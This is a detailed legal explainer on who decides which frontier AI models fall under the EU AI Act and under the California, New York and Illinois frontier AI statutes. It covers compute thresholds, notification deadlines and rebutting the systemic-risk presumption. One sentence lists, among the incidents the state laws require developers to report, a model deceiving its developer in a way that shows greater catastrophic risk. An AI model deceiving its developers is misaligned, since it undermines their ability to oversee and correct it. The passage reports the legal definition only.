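# Who decides which frontier AI models are covered: regulator designation in the EU and developer self-classification in US states

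## What the laws cover and the two ways of deciding it

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding tools and software agents. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act. Since then, California has passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Each law has a test for which models or developers are covered, meaning subject to its duties. Few models are covered, and every test relies mainly on the amount of computation used in training.

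The laws differ over who decides whether a model is covered. In the EU, a regulator, the European Commission, can formally decide that a named model is covered, which is called designation. In the three states, no official decides in advance. Each developer decides for itself whether the statute applies, which is called self-classification, and the state's attorney general can later sue if the developer got it wrong. The difference matters mainly in a coverage dispute, when a developer and a public authority disagree about whether a model is covered.

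### Training compute

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts those numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends the measure as a tool for regulators, counts operations of every type, but most are floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts.

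FLOP measures a total, not a speed. A chip's speed is a number of operations per second, and the two are easy to mix up: the California legislature's own analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), at one point glosses FLOP as operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, running for a week:

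312 × 10^12 operations per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure, and about a year to perform 10^26, the states' figure. Real training runs get less than the rated speed out of each chip, though newer chips are faster. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the hardware would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They used 2024 prices that they called optimistic, and excluded staff and experiments along the way.

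Legislators had a practical reason to count operations, because a developer knows the count early. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, developers have to set aside computing resources in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The obvious alternatives come later, since nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. Heim and Koessler add that a developer could tune a benchmark score to stay under a limit without making the model much weaker, whereas cutting compute usually reduces capability. They also note that a cloud provider could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. California wrote similar considerations into SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database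 copy of the statute, when the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must weigh, among other factors, how early and how simply a developer can determine coverage and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The other reason was that more compute used to produce a more capable model fairly reliably. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws, and lower error tended to go with better performance on useful tasks. The Assembly committee wrote that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'". Heim and Koessler were more cautious. Compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose, so they called compute a very crude proxy for risk and recommended it only as a first filter, followed by closer examination. They added that the proxy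 could weaken because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, and because work done after the main training run could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

California's politicians knew of the problem. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted. In its analysis of SB 53 a year later, the committee conceded that efficiency gains may lower the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. The legislature kept the 10^26 threshold anyway. Of the two reasons for using compute, the ability to count it early has held up better, because a developer can still forecast its own compute regardless of what the figure now implies about capability. The link to capability was always the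 weaker reason, and it leaves much of the room for disputes over coverage, since a powerful model can fall under the threshold and an unremarkable one can exceed it.

### The four laws side by side

In the EU, the extra duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which means being at least as capable as the leading models of the day. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise. The second is designation by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, under criteria that include compute, benchmark results and numbers of users.

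The state laws have no such second route to coverage. They define a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is one that has trained or begun training such a model. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the definitions in the three statutes as materially identical.

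| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for heavier duties | Over $500 million for heavier duties | Over $500 million for heavier duties |
| Authority | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
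| Date of application | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| First determination of coverage | The developer, by notifying the Commission | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Last determination of coverage | The Commission, subject to review by the EU courts | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues |

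Because the state threshold is ten times the EU's, the EU presumes that some models are covered that the states leave out. The number of models above the state threshold is uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) put the number at only a handful in July 2026, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

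The threshold also has a different legal role in the EU than in the US states. In the EU, reaching it is evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities, so a provider (the AI Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) can concede that its model reached the threshold and still argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold. Under the state laws, the threshold is the definition, so the parties can dispute only the count. A developer can't exempt a model at 1.1 × 10^26 by proving it harmless, and an attorney general can't bring a model at 9 × 10^25 under the law by proving it dangerous.

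### Where the two designs overlap

Neither system relies only on regulator designation or only on self-classification. In the EU, providers assess their own models before any official does. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model meets the high-impact test must notify the Commission within two weeks and include the information needed to show that the model meets it. If a provider concludes that its model is below the threshold and doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission has to learn of the model some other way before it can designate it.

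Under the state laws, a public body makes the final decision on coverage. An attorney general who believes that a developer has wrongly treated itself as exempt can sue for a civil penalty, and the court would have to decide whether the law covered the developer before it could find a violation. New York and Illinois are somewhat closer to the European model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and lets that office fine a company that fails to file, after notice and a hearing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, gives an emergency management agency the same power. Either body would presumably have to find that a company was a large frontier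 developer before fining it for not filing.

California's final text, by contrast, leaves any change to the definitions to the legislature, with the Department of Technology as adviser. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Even then, the Attorney General could have changed only the general rule, not decided whether a named model was covered.

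The two designs differ more in when the official decision on coverage comes than in who judges first. The Commission can rule on a model's status as a separate question, before anyone has broken a rule, while in an attorney general's suit coverage comes up only as one element of an alleged violation.

### What turns on coverage

A developer that loses a coverage dispute in the EU takes on duties beyond those it already has. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the requirements for every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. According to Steptoe, the AI Office generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Systemic-risk status adds notification, risk assessment and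 mitigation, serious-incident reporting, and cybersecurity for the model. A provider without a model in that class still deals with the regulator. The states have no such lower tier, so a developer that neither has nor is training a frontier model has no duties under the three laws.

Every frontier developer above the state threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering details such as its release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion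 in property damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an independent third party.

California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue a developer must have to count as large, so a single fine gives developers little reason to contest coverage. The published framework is probably a stronger reason. A large developer that departs from its own framework violates the statute, so the state can enforce safety commitments that used to be voluntary. Governments want coverage because without it they have no right to the documents or the incident reports.

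Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly committee, and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring. This is some evidence that the largest developers find the duties acceptable, but a company can back a law and still deny that it covers a particular model.

### The model, the developer and the incident

These laws raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a model is covered, which in the states depends only on training compute. The second is whether a developer is covered and how heavy its obligations are. The third is whether the developer must report a particular incident.

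A company with $300 million in annual revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and its model is a frontier model. It must provide the short transparency report and the incident reports. It does not need a framework and is not subject to the attorney general's civil penalties, because under all three statutes those apply only to large frontier developers. If its revenue passes $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer the following January, even if it has trained nothing new. The same would happen if a big enough corporation bought it, since the revenue of affiliates counts. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest training run used 6 × 10^25 operations is outside the state laws, but the EU presumption, which does not depend on revenue, applies to its model.

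All three state laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things: tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model's use of deception against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The theft of a covered model's parameters would therefore not meet the definition by itself if nobody came to harm. The duty to report incidents does not extend to models below the threshold, though California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving those as well.

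When something goes wrong and a developer files no report, an outsider cannot tell why. The developer may have concluded that the model is under the 10^26 compute threshold, or that the model is covered but the event does not have to be reported. An attorney general who sued over the missing report would have to prove that the model was covered, that the event had to be reported, and that the developer had enough revenue to be penalized.

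## The EU duty to notify within two weeks

The EU tries to avoid this kind of uncertainty by requiring developers to notify the Commission themselves. Article 52(1) of the AI Act sets a two-week deadline, which usually falls before a provider has finished training the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest account of how the duty works, and no later version appears to have replaced them as of December 2026. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

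### The condition that triggers the duty

Article 52(1) requires a notice for any model that has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The 10^25 FLOP presumption is in a separate paragraph, so strictly the duty depends on capability, and compute is only evidence of it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider currently has to notify only when its model passes 10^25 FLOP or when it heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Article 52(1), read literally, is broader. It would also require a notice for a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best models on the market, because that model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's position will change only if it adopts a delegated act (secondary legislation that it can issue itself) to move the threshold or add other indicators, such as benchmark scores. In its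 online answers to common questions, the Commission likewise says that it expects no notice from a provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission has designated the model.

The compute threshold makes the duty to notify much easier to apply, since a provider only has to count its own compute, but the Commission has to find strong models below the threshold itself.

The model must also be general-purpose. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that can only forecast the weather would probably not have to give notice, because the guidelines exclude such narrow models regardless of compute.

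### When the two weeks start

Under Article 52(1), the two weeks start when the requirement "is met" or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. A model meets the compute requirement when its running compute total passes 10^25 FLOP, usually partway through training. The developer nearly always knows beforehand that this will happen, because it has to reserve its chips well in advance.

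Recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, also says that early notice is meant to let the AI Office prepare for the model's arrival and let the provider start discussing compliance with the Office. It adds that early notice matters most for models that a provider plans to release as open source, since safety measures may be harder to put in place after release. Once other people have downloaded a model's parameters, its developer has no practical way to get them back.

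The Commission's procedure starts before the large pre-training run (the long first phase of training that gives a model its general abilities), when a provider should estimate the total compute it will use. If the estimate is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the provider should track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

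If a provider plans a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady 2 × 10^23 FLOP per day, the run will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold after 50 days.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The provider settles its plan and estimates 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | It knows that the model will pass 10^25, so the two weeks start |
| 25 January | The two weeks end | Last day for the notice |
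| 1 February | Pre-training starts | In the Commission's view, the model's lifecycle begins |
| 23 March | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP | The model meets the condition, and the systemic-risk duties begin |
| 6 April | Two weeks have passed since the crossing | This would be the last day for the notice if only the crossing counted |
| 1 June | Pre-training ends | None for the notice |

The second starting point brings the deadline forward by ten weeks, to a date before training has even begun.

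Suppose instead that the provider plans only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It owes no notice in January, and it finishes pre-training in mid-March. On 10 May it decides to improve the model with another round of training, which will add 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The two weeks run from that decision, so it must notify by 24 May. If the extra round starts on 17 May at the same daily rate, the model will not pass the threshold until 27 May.

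The word "known" makes it unclear when the two weeks begin. According to the guidelines, a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, which is a lower standard than knowing that it will. Suppose a company has reserved enough chips for 2 × 10^25 FLOP but intends to stop at 9 × 10^24 if the early results are disappointing. It does not know that it will pass the threshold, but under the guidelines it probably ought to notify. The Act also doesn't specify whether the knowledge that counts is that of the engineer who makes the estimate or that of the executive who approves the budget. Because all this happens inside the company, in a dispute the Commission would have to work out from planning documents when the two weeks began. A cautious provider will notify as soon as it has a serious estimate, since it loses little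 if it later cancels the run.

### Who notifies, and what the notice contains

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the organization that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If company A pays company B to train a model and then releases it as its own, A must notify. In a consortium, the coordinator usually counts as the provider. A provider based outside the EU has the same duty and must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. A cloud company that only rents out chips has no duty to notify, because this part of the Act regulates only providers.

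A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is as well, and the modifier must send its own notice. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original's compute should use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as the threshold. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

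When the original provider develops a model further, the Commission treats everything built from the same large pre-training run as one model. A new product name therefore does not by itself require a new notice, and one notice could cover several commercial releases.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the notice must mainly give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. A provider can attach an argument that its model poses no systemic risk. The guidelines direct providers to file the notice through EU SEND, an online system for confidential documents. Providers submit safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports separately through the same system. The notice alone therefore gives the AI Office an estimate of the model's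 compute but very little information about what the model will be able to do.

### Duties while a notice is pending

A model enters the systemic-risk class automatically when it meets the condition, without the Commission's approval. Its provider must comply with the extra duties from that moment, even while contesting the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

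So a provider with a correct objection may still have to comply until the Commission accepts it. If the provider in the table had attached arguments to its January notice and the Commission had accepted them on 1 July, the duties would still have applied for 100 days from 23 March. This gives providers a reason to send their evidence early, and they cannot delay the duties by filing a weak objection.

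It is less clear what the provider must do between giving notice and crossing the threshold. The guidelines tie the duties to the moment when the model meets the condition, which suggests that only the notice is due before then. Arguably, not even the notice should be due that early, because a model still in training is not yet a general-purpose model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and recital 97 says that providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

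The argument is somewhat persuasive for the heavier duties, but it fits badly with Article 52(1), which clearly provides for some notices before a model has met the condition. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission tells providers to notify it when they are developing a systemic-risk model, and refers to models "to be placed on the EU market".

### Models kept off the EU market or inside the company

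A developer that never places its model on the EU market is not a provider under the Act and does not have to notify the Commission, however much compute it used. But if a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product that it sells in the EU, the Commission will treat the developer as the provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider and would have to report the compute of a training run that it did not carry out.

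The Act does not expressly cover a developer that decides to enter the EU market only after training its model. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the American market alone and decides a year later to launch it in Europe. Both starting points in Article 52(1) have long passed, yet the company had no duty to notify at the time. The most sensible reading is probably that the two weeks start when the company decides to enter the EU market, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines specify this.

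It is harder to tell whether a company has placed a model on the EU market when it uses the model only internally. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that runs a model for its own staff does not obviously supply it to anyone. The European Commission nonetheless says in its online answers that internal use counts "at least" when it is essential for providing a product or service to others or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. That wording leaves room for other internal uses to count.

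*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out two legal routes to covering internal models. One relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A company that builds an internal tool around its model might fit this description. The other interprets "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. The first looks stronger because it rests on the recital's wording, while the second requires setting aside the idea of supplying the model to somebody else. The exclusion for research, development and prototyping is an obstacle to both. Article 2(6) also excludes from the Act any model built and used solely for scientific research and development.

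A company that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in the EU would fairly clearly be covered, since that affects people's rights. If the model wrote code for the company's public chatbot, coverage would depend on whether its work was essential to the service. The argument for falling outside the Act would be strongest for a model that only helped researchers design its successor. A developer planning to release a model in the EU must notify the Commission based on the compute estimate anyway, so these distinctions mainly matter for powerful models that a company intends to keep internal. The Commission may never learn of those models unless it asks.

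### Late and missing notices

No separate rule covers late notices. A provider that has not notified the Commission when the two weeks end has broken Article 52(1), and notifying late does not postpone its other duties, which apply from the day the model met the condition. If the provider never notifies, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out, and the duties still apply from that same day. In the example, a provider that the Commission caught on 1 September 2027 would have missed the January deadline and gone more than five months without meeting its duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and security.

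The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most a few million dollars for a single violation in the three states. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed other parts of the Act, did not change that date.

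For the year before that, providers had to notify, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so. A provider that was already training a systemic-risk model for the EU market on 2 August 2025 had to notify by 16 August 2025. The guidelines say that, from August 2026, the Commission will enforce against providers who are not fully compliant on that date. This suggests that the Commission is unlikely to act against a provider who notified late but within the first year, but could act against one who had still not notified in August 2026.

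A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this deadline presumably covers the notice too. The Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so a version released in late 2026 may fall within this grace period. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a powerful model's release date whether a notice is due.

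The AI Office can now formally request information from providers, and it sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. He takes the requests to mean that the office expects providers to have already checked whether they meet the systemic-risk criteria. Under the Act, as Wilson Sonsini notes, a provider can be fined just for ignoring a request or giving inaccurate information, so keeping quiet about a model is now riskier than it was in the first year.

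### How many notices there have been

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published a count of the notices. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* mentions only that the AI Office has "received information" from providers and held technical discussions with them. The notices are confidential.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No such list seems to be public, although the duty to notify is more than a year old. The AI Office must have at least a working list, because Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions in August. It is unknown whether the Office drew that list from providers' notices or from its own estimates.

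## Rebutting the EU presumption of systemic risk

In the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, Article 52(2) lets a provider use its notice to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated that the model poses no systemic risk, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

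The provider bears the burden of proof, so the European Commission does not have to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP is dangerous or even especially capable. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission must show a provider facing rejection a draft of the decision, let it respond and see the file, and give reasons in the final decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the extra duties apply while the provider waits.

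If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, it can reverse that decision if it was based on substantially incomplete or misleading information. It can also later designate the same model under the separate criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

### What a provider can argue

Under the guidelines, a provider can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but still poses no systemic risk.

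Read literally, Article 52(2) covers only the second argument, because it applies to a model that "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities. The Commission also allows the first argument, relying on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risks as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A model that lacks those capabilities therefore cannot pose systemic risks. The Commission's reading is sensible, because otherwise a provider could not contest the capabilities that the law presumes from its model's compute.

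The second argument looks very hard to win. A systemic risk can spread at scale and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The provider would have to explain why a model as capable as the world's best could not foreseeably do such harm. Having few users would not be enough, since foreseeable harm counts even without wide reach.

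Safety measures do not rebut the presumption either. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. A provider could object that a model's training to refuse dangerous requests is one of its "specific characteristics". But the Commission has the better argument, because if such training took a model out of the systemic-risk class, the Act would no longer require the provider to maintain the model's refusals.

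It is less clear whether filtering training data counts as a safety measure or a missing capability. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data, and the model learns little virology as a result. The guidelines invite providers to describe how they selected their data, because this affects what a model can do. The developer could present the filtering as evidence that the model is weak in virology, but it would also have to show that users could not easily restore the missing knowledge.

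The main evidence for the first argument is benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can forecast its results, for example by training much smaller versions and extrapolating from their scores. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, input and output types, expected tool use, and context length (how much text it can take in at once).

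A narrow purpose usually matters earlier, when determining whether a model is general-purpose at all. The provider of a model that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather therefore has no presumption to rebut. A model that writes excellent code but mediocre prose is probably still general-purpose, so its provider would have to compare it with the most advanced models to rebut the presumption.

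### A moving standard

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission accepts that this level changes over time. As the best models improve, a provider whose model stays the same has a better argument for rebutting the presumption.

The guidelines compare the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". A provider that notifies in January, before training starts, therefore has to compare the model it expects to have in June with January's most advanced models, even if those are out of date by June. If its rebuttal fails, it has no clear right to try again when the frontier has moved, because the Act's reassessment procedure is for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4).

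The definition also leaves unclear which models are "the most advanced". The phrase could mean the top two or three, or a much larger group that is ahead of most of the market. The definition doesn't specify whether a model must match the leaders in general or only in one important area.

### An example at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. It forecasts that the model will average 61 percent on ten public benchmarks, give or take 4 points. The three leading models average between 80 and 84 percent and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, 25 times as much as the company plans to use. The company expects its model to trail all three by at least 10 points on every benchmark. The leading models of 18 months earlier scored about 61 percent.

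The company's strongest argument is that its model would not meet the definition. Even at 65 percent, the top of its forecast, the model would be 15 points behind the weakest of the three leaders, so it would not match them. The model also exceeds the threshold by only a factor of two, while the leaders have exceeded it by a factor of 50. This matters because the guidelines require the Commission to consider how far a model is above the threshold.

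The Commission's best reply is that the Act allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally". If being 18 months behind were enough, most models between 10^25 and perhaps 5 × 10^25 FLOP could leave the class, and leaving would no longer be exceptional. The Act's remedy for an outdated threshold is for the Commission to raise it for everyone by delegated act. The Commission could add that the company chose the benchmarks, that forecasts can be wrong, and that more training or better tools could close part of the gap after release. It could also argue that a model able to help with a cyberattack can still do harm when a better model exists.

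That last point is a reasonable criticism of the law, but it does not rebut the company's argument, because the legislature chose a relative definition. The company should probably win on these facts, as long as its benchmarks cover the dangerous areas as well as general ability. Its case would be much weaker if it trailed by only 2 points on a biology test, because that gap would be within the forecast's margin of error and biology is one of the areas where matching the leaders matters most.

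### The precedent of the Digital Markets Act

The closest tested precedent is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on very large online platforms, called gatekeepers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and also runs a service that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. A company that meets these thresholds can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it "exceptionally" does not meet the underlying requirements, which is almost the same wording as in Article 52(2).

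In July 2023, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption that it was a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU, but ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China, that its EU turnover was low, and that TikTok users commonly used rival networks. The Commission rejected these arguments and designated ByteDance a gatekeeper that September.

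In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the General Court of the European Union upheld the decision. ByteDance had argued that "doubts" about the presumption should be enough to trigger a fuller investigation. The court required arguments that call the presumption into question with "a high degree of plausibility", but did not require the company to disprove it conclusively. It also held that the Commission cannot dismiss an argument merely because it is not expressed in figures.

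Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a legal blog post on ByteDance's appeal, notes that the court found one error, which was that the Commission had treated ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. ByteDance still lost, because it had not shown that anything prevented it from using its worldwide value to expand in Europe.

Public records show no decision in the appeal, case C-627/24 P, as of early December 2026. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice on the case, proposed on 15 October that the Court dismiss the appeal. Biondi kept the high standard, describing the necessary arguments as "genuinely compelling". The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court.

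Several other companies have succeeded:

| Service | Commission's response to the arguments | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's browser, Gmail, Outlook | Accepted outright | Not designated |
| Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after market investigations | Not designated; a challenge prompted by the browser company Opera is before the General Court |
| iMessage | Accepted after a market investigation | Not designated |
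| TikTok | Rejected | Upheld by the General Court; appeal pending |
| Messenger | Rejected | Upheld by the General Court in June 2026 |
| Facebook Marketplace | Rejected | Designation repealed in 2025 and annulled in June 2026 |

So the presumption can be rebutted in practice, even for services with millions of users. Bing and Edge are the most encouraging examples for a trailing AI developer, since both are far smaller than Google's competing search engine and browser. But citing them would not be enough. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), Meta pointed to services that had escaped designation, and the General Court of the European Union replied that Meta had not shown that their situations were comparable to Messenger's.

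In the same case, Meta argued that 73 percent of people used more than one messaging service, but the figure covered only Germany in 2021. The court agreed with the Commission that this was not enough to assess the whole EU. An AI provider that submitted one favorable benchmark would probably have the same problem.

### How far the analogy holds

The DMA has an intermediate step that the AI Act lacks. If a company's arguments seriously challenge the presumption without settling the matter, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. According to Schrepel, Biondi thinks it must open one. Under the AI Act, the Commission can only accept or reject the arguments. It is unclear how the Commission should treat a provider whose arguments are well supported but leave some doubt. Article 52(3) requires rejection when the arguments are poorly substantiated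 *and* the provider has failed to demonstrate its point, and this provider has failed only on the second count.

The standard of proof may also differ from the DMA's. The General Court based the DMA's high standard on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", but only "exceptionally" appears in Article 52. The Commission added "manifestly" in its guidelines, where it asks whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. A provider could argue that the Commission has applied a stricter test than the legislature adopted. The Commission could answer that Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" that there is no systemic risk, which is arguably harder than calling a presumption into question.

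Rebuttals under the two laws also depend on different facts. A platform can rely on the circumstances in which its service operates, and it has three years of user numbers. An AI provider must rely on the characteristics of the model and may have only a forecast, so applying the DMA's rules on evidence to AI without adjustment is risky. Biondi would require a company to submit all its rebuttal evidence with the notification. If the courts read Article 52(2) the same way, a provider that notified before training could not add the finished model's actual scores, which are better evidence than any forecast.

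The DMA is therefore a good guide to who has the burden and how specific the evidence must be, but a weaker guide to how convincing it must be, because that depends on wording that differs between the two laws.

### Challenging a rejection in court

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which ByteDance used, lets a provider ask the General Court to annul a rejection. The provider has two months from the day it receives the decision to file, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

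The provider has to wait for a final decision before suing. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court dismissed as inadmissible Apple's actions over iMessage, a service the Commission never designated. A suit over a draft rejection would probably be inadmissible too.

A court challenge does not suspend the provider's duties. Article 278 of the treaty allows the court to suspend a decision, but the court refused ByteDance's application for interim measures in February 2024. Suspending the rejection would not help an AI provider, because its duties come from the Act and the model would remain in the class. The provider would need an order that temporarily released it from the duties themselves.

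The court generally considers only evidence that the company gave the Commission. In Meta's case it refused to consider a document about Messenger that Meta had first produced in court. A provider should therefore put its whole case to the Commission, including in its response to the draft decision.

Meta did win on Marketplace, Facebook's buying and selling service. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026), Meta had limited the number of listings per user at the end of July 2023, five weeks before the designation. The Commission relied only on data from the previous three years and did not properly explain the effect of the change. The court annulled that part of the decision because it judges a decision by the facts on the day the Commission adopts it.

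The guidelines propose comparing a provider's model only with the leading models at the time of notification. The provider could challenge that comparison if the Commission took eight months to reject its arguments and much stronger models came out in that time.

A provider that wins in court might still not gain much. Annulment cancels a decision from the start, but the Commission would then have to reconsider the provider's arguments, and the presumption would probably apply until it did. ByteDance's case took eight months on a fast track, and Meta waited almost two years and nine months after its designation for a ruling. An AI model may be obsolete by the time the court rules, although the ruling could still help a provider that the Commission had fined in the meantime.

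### Rebuttals so far

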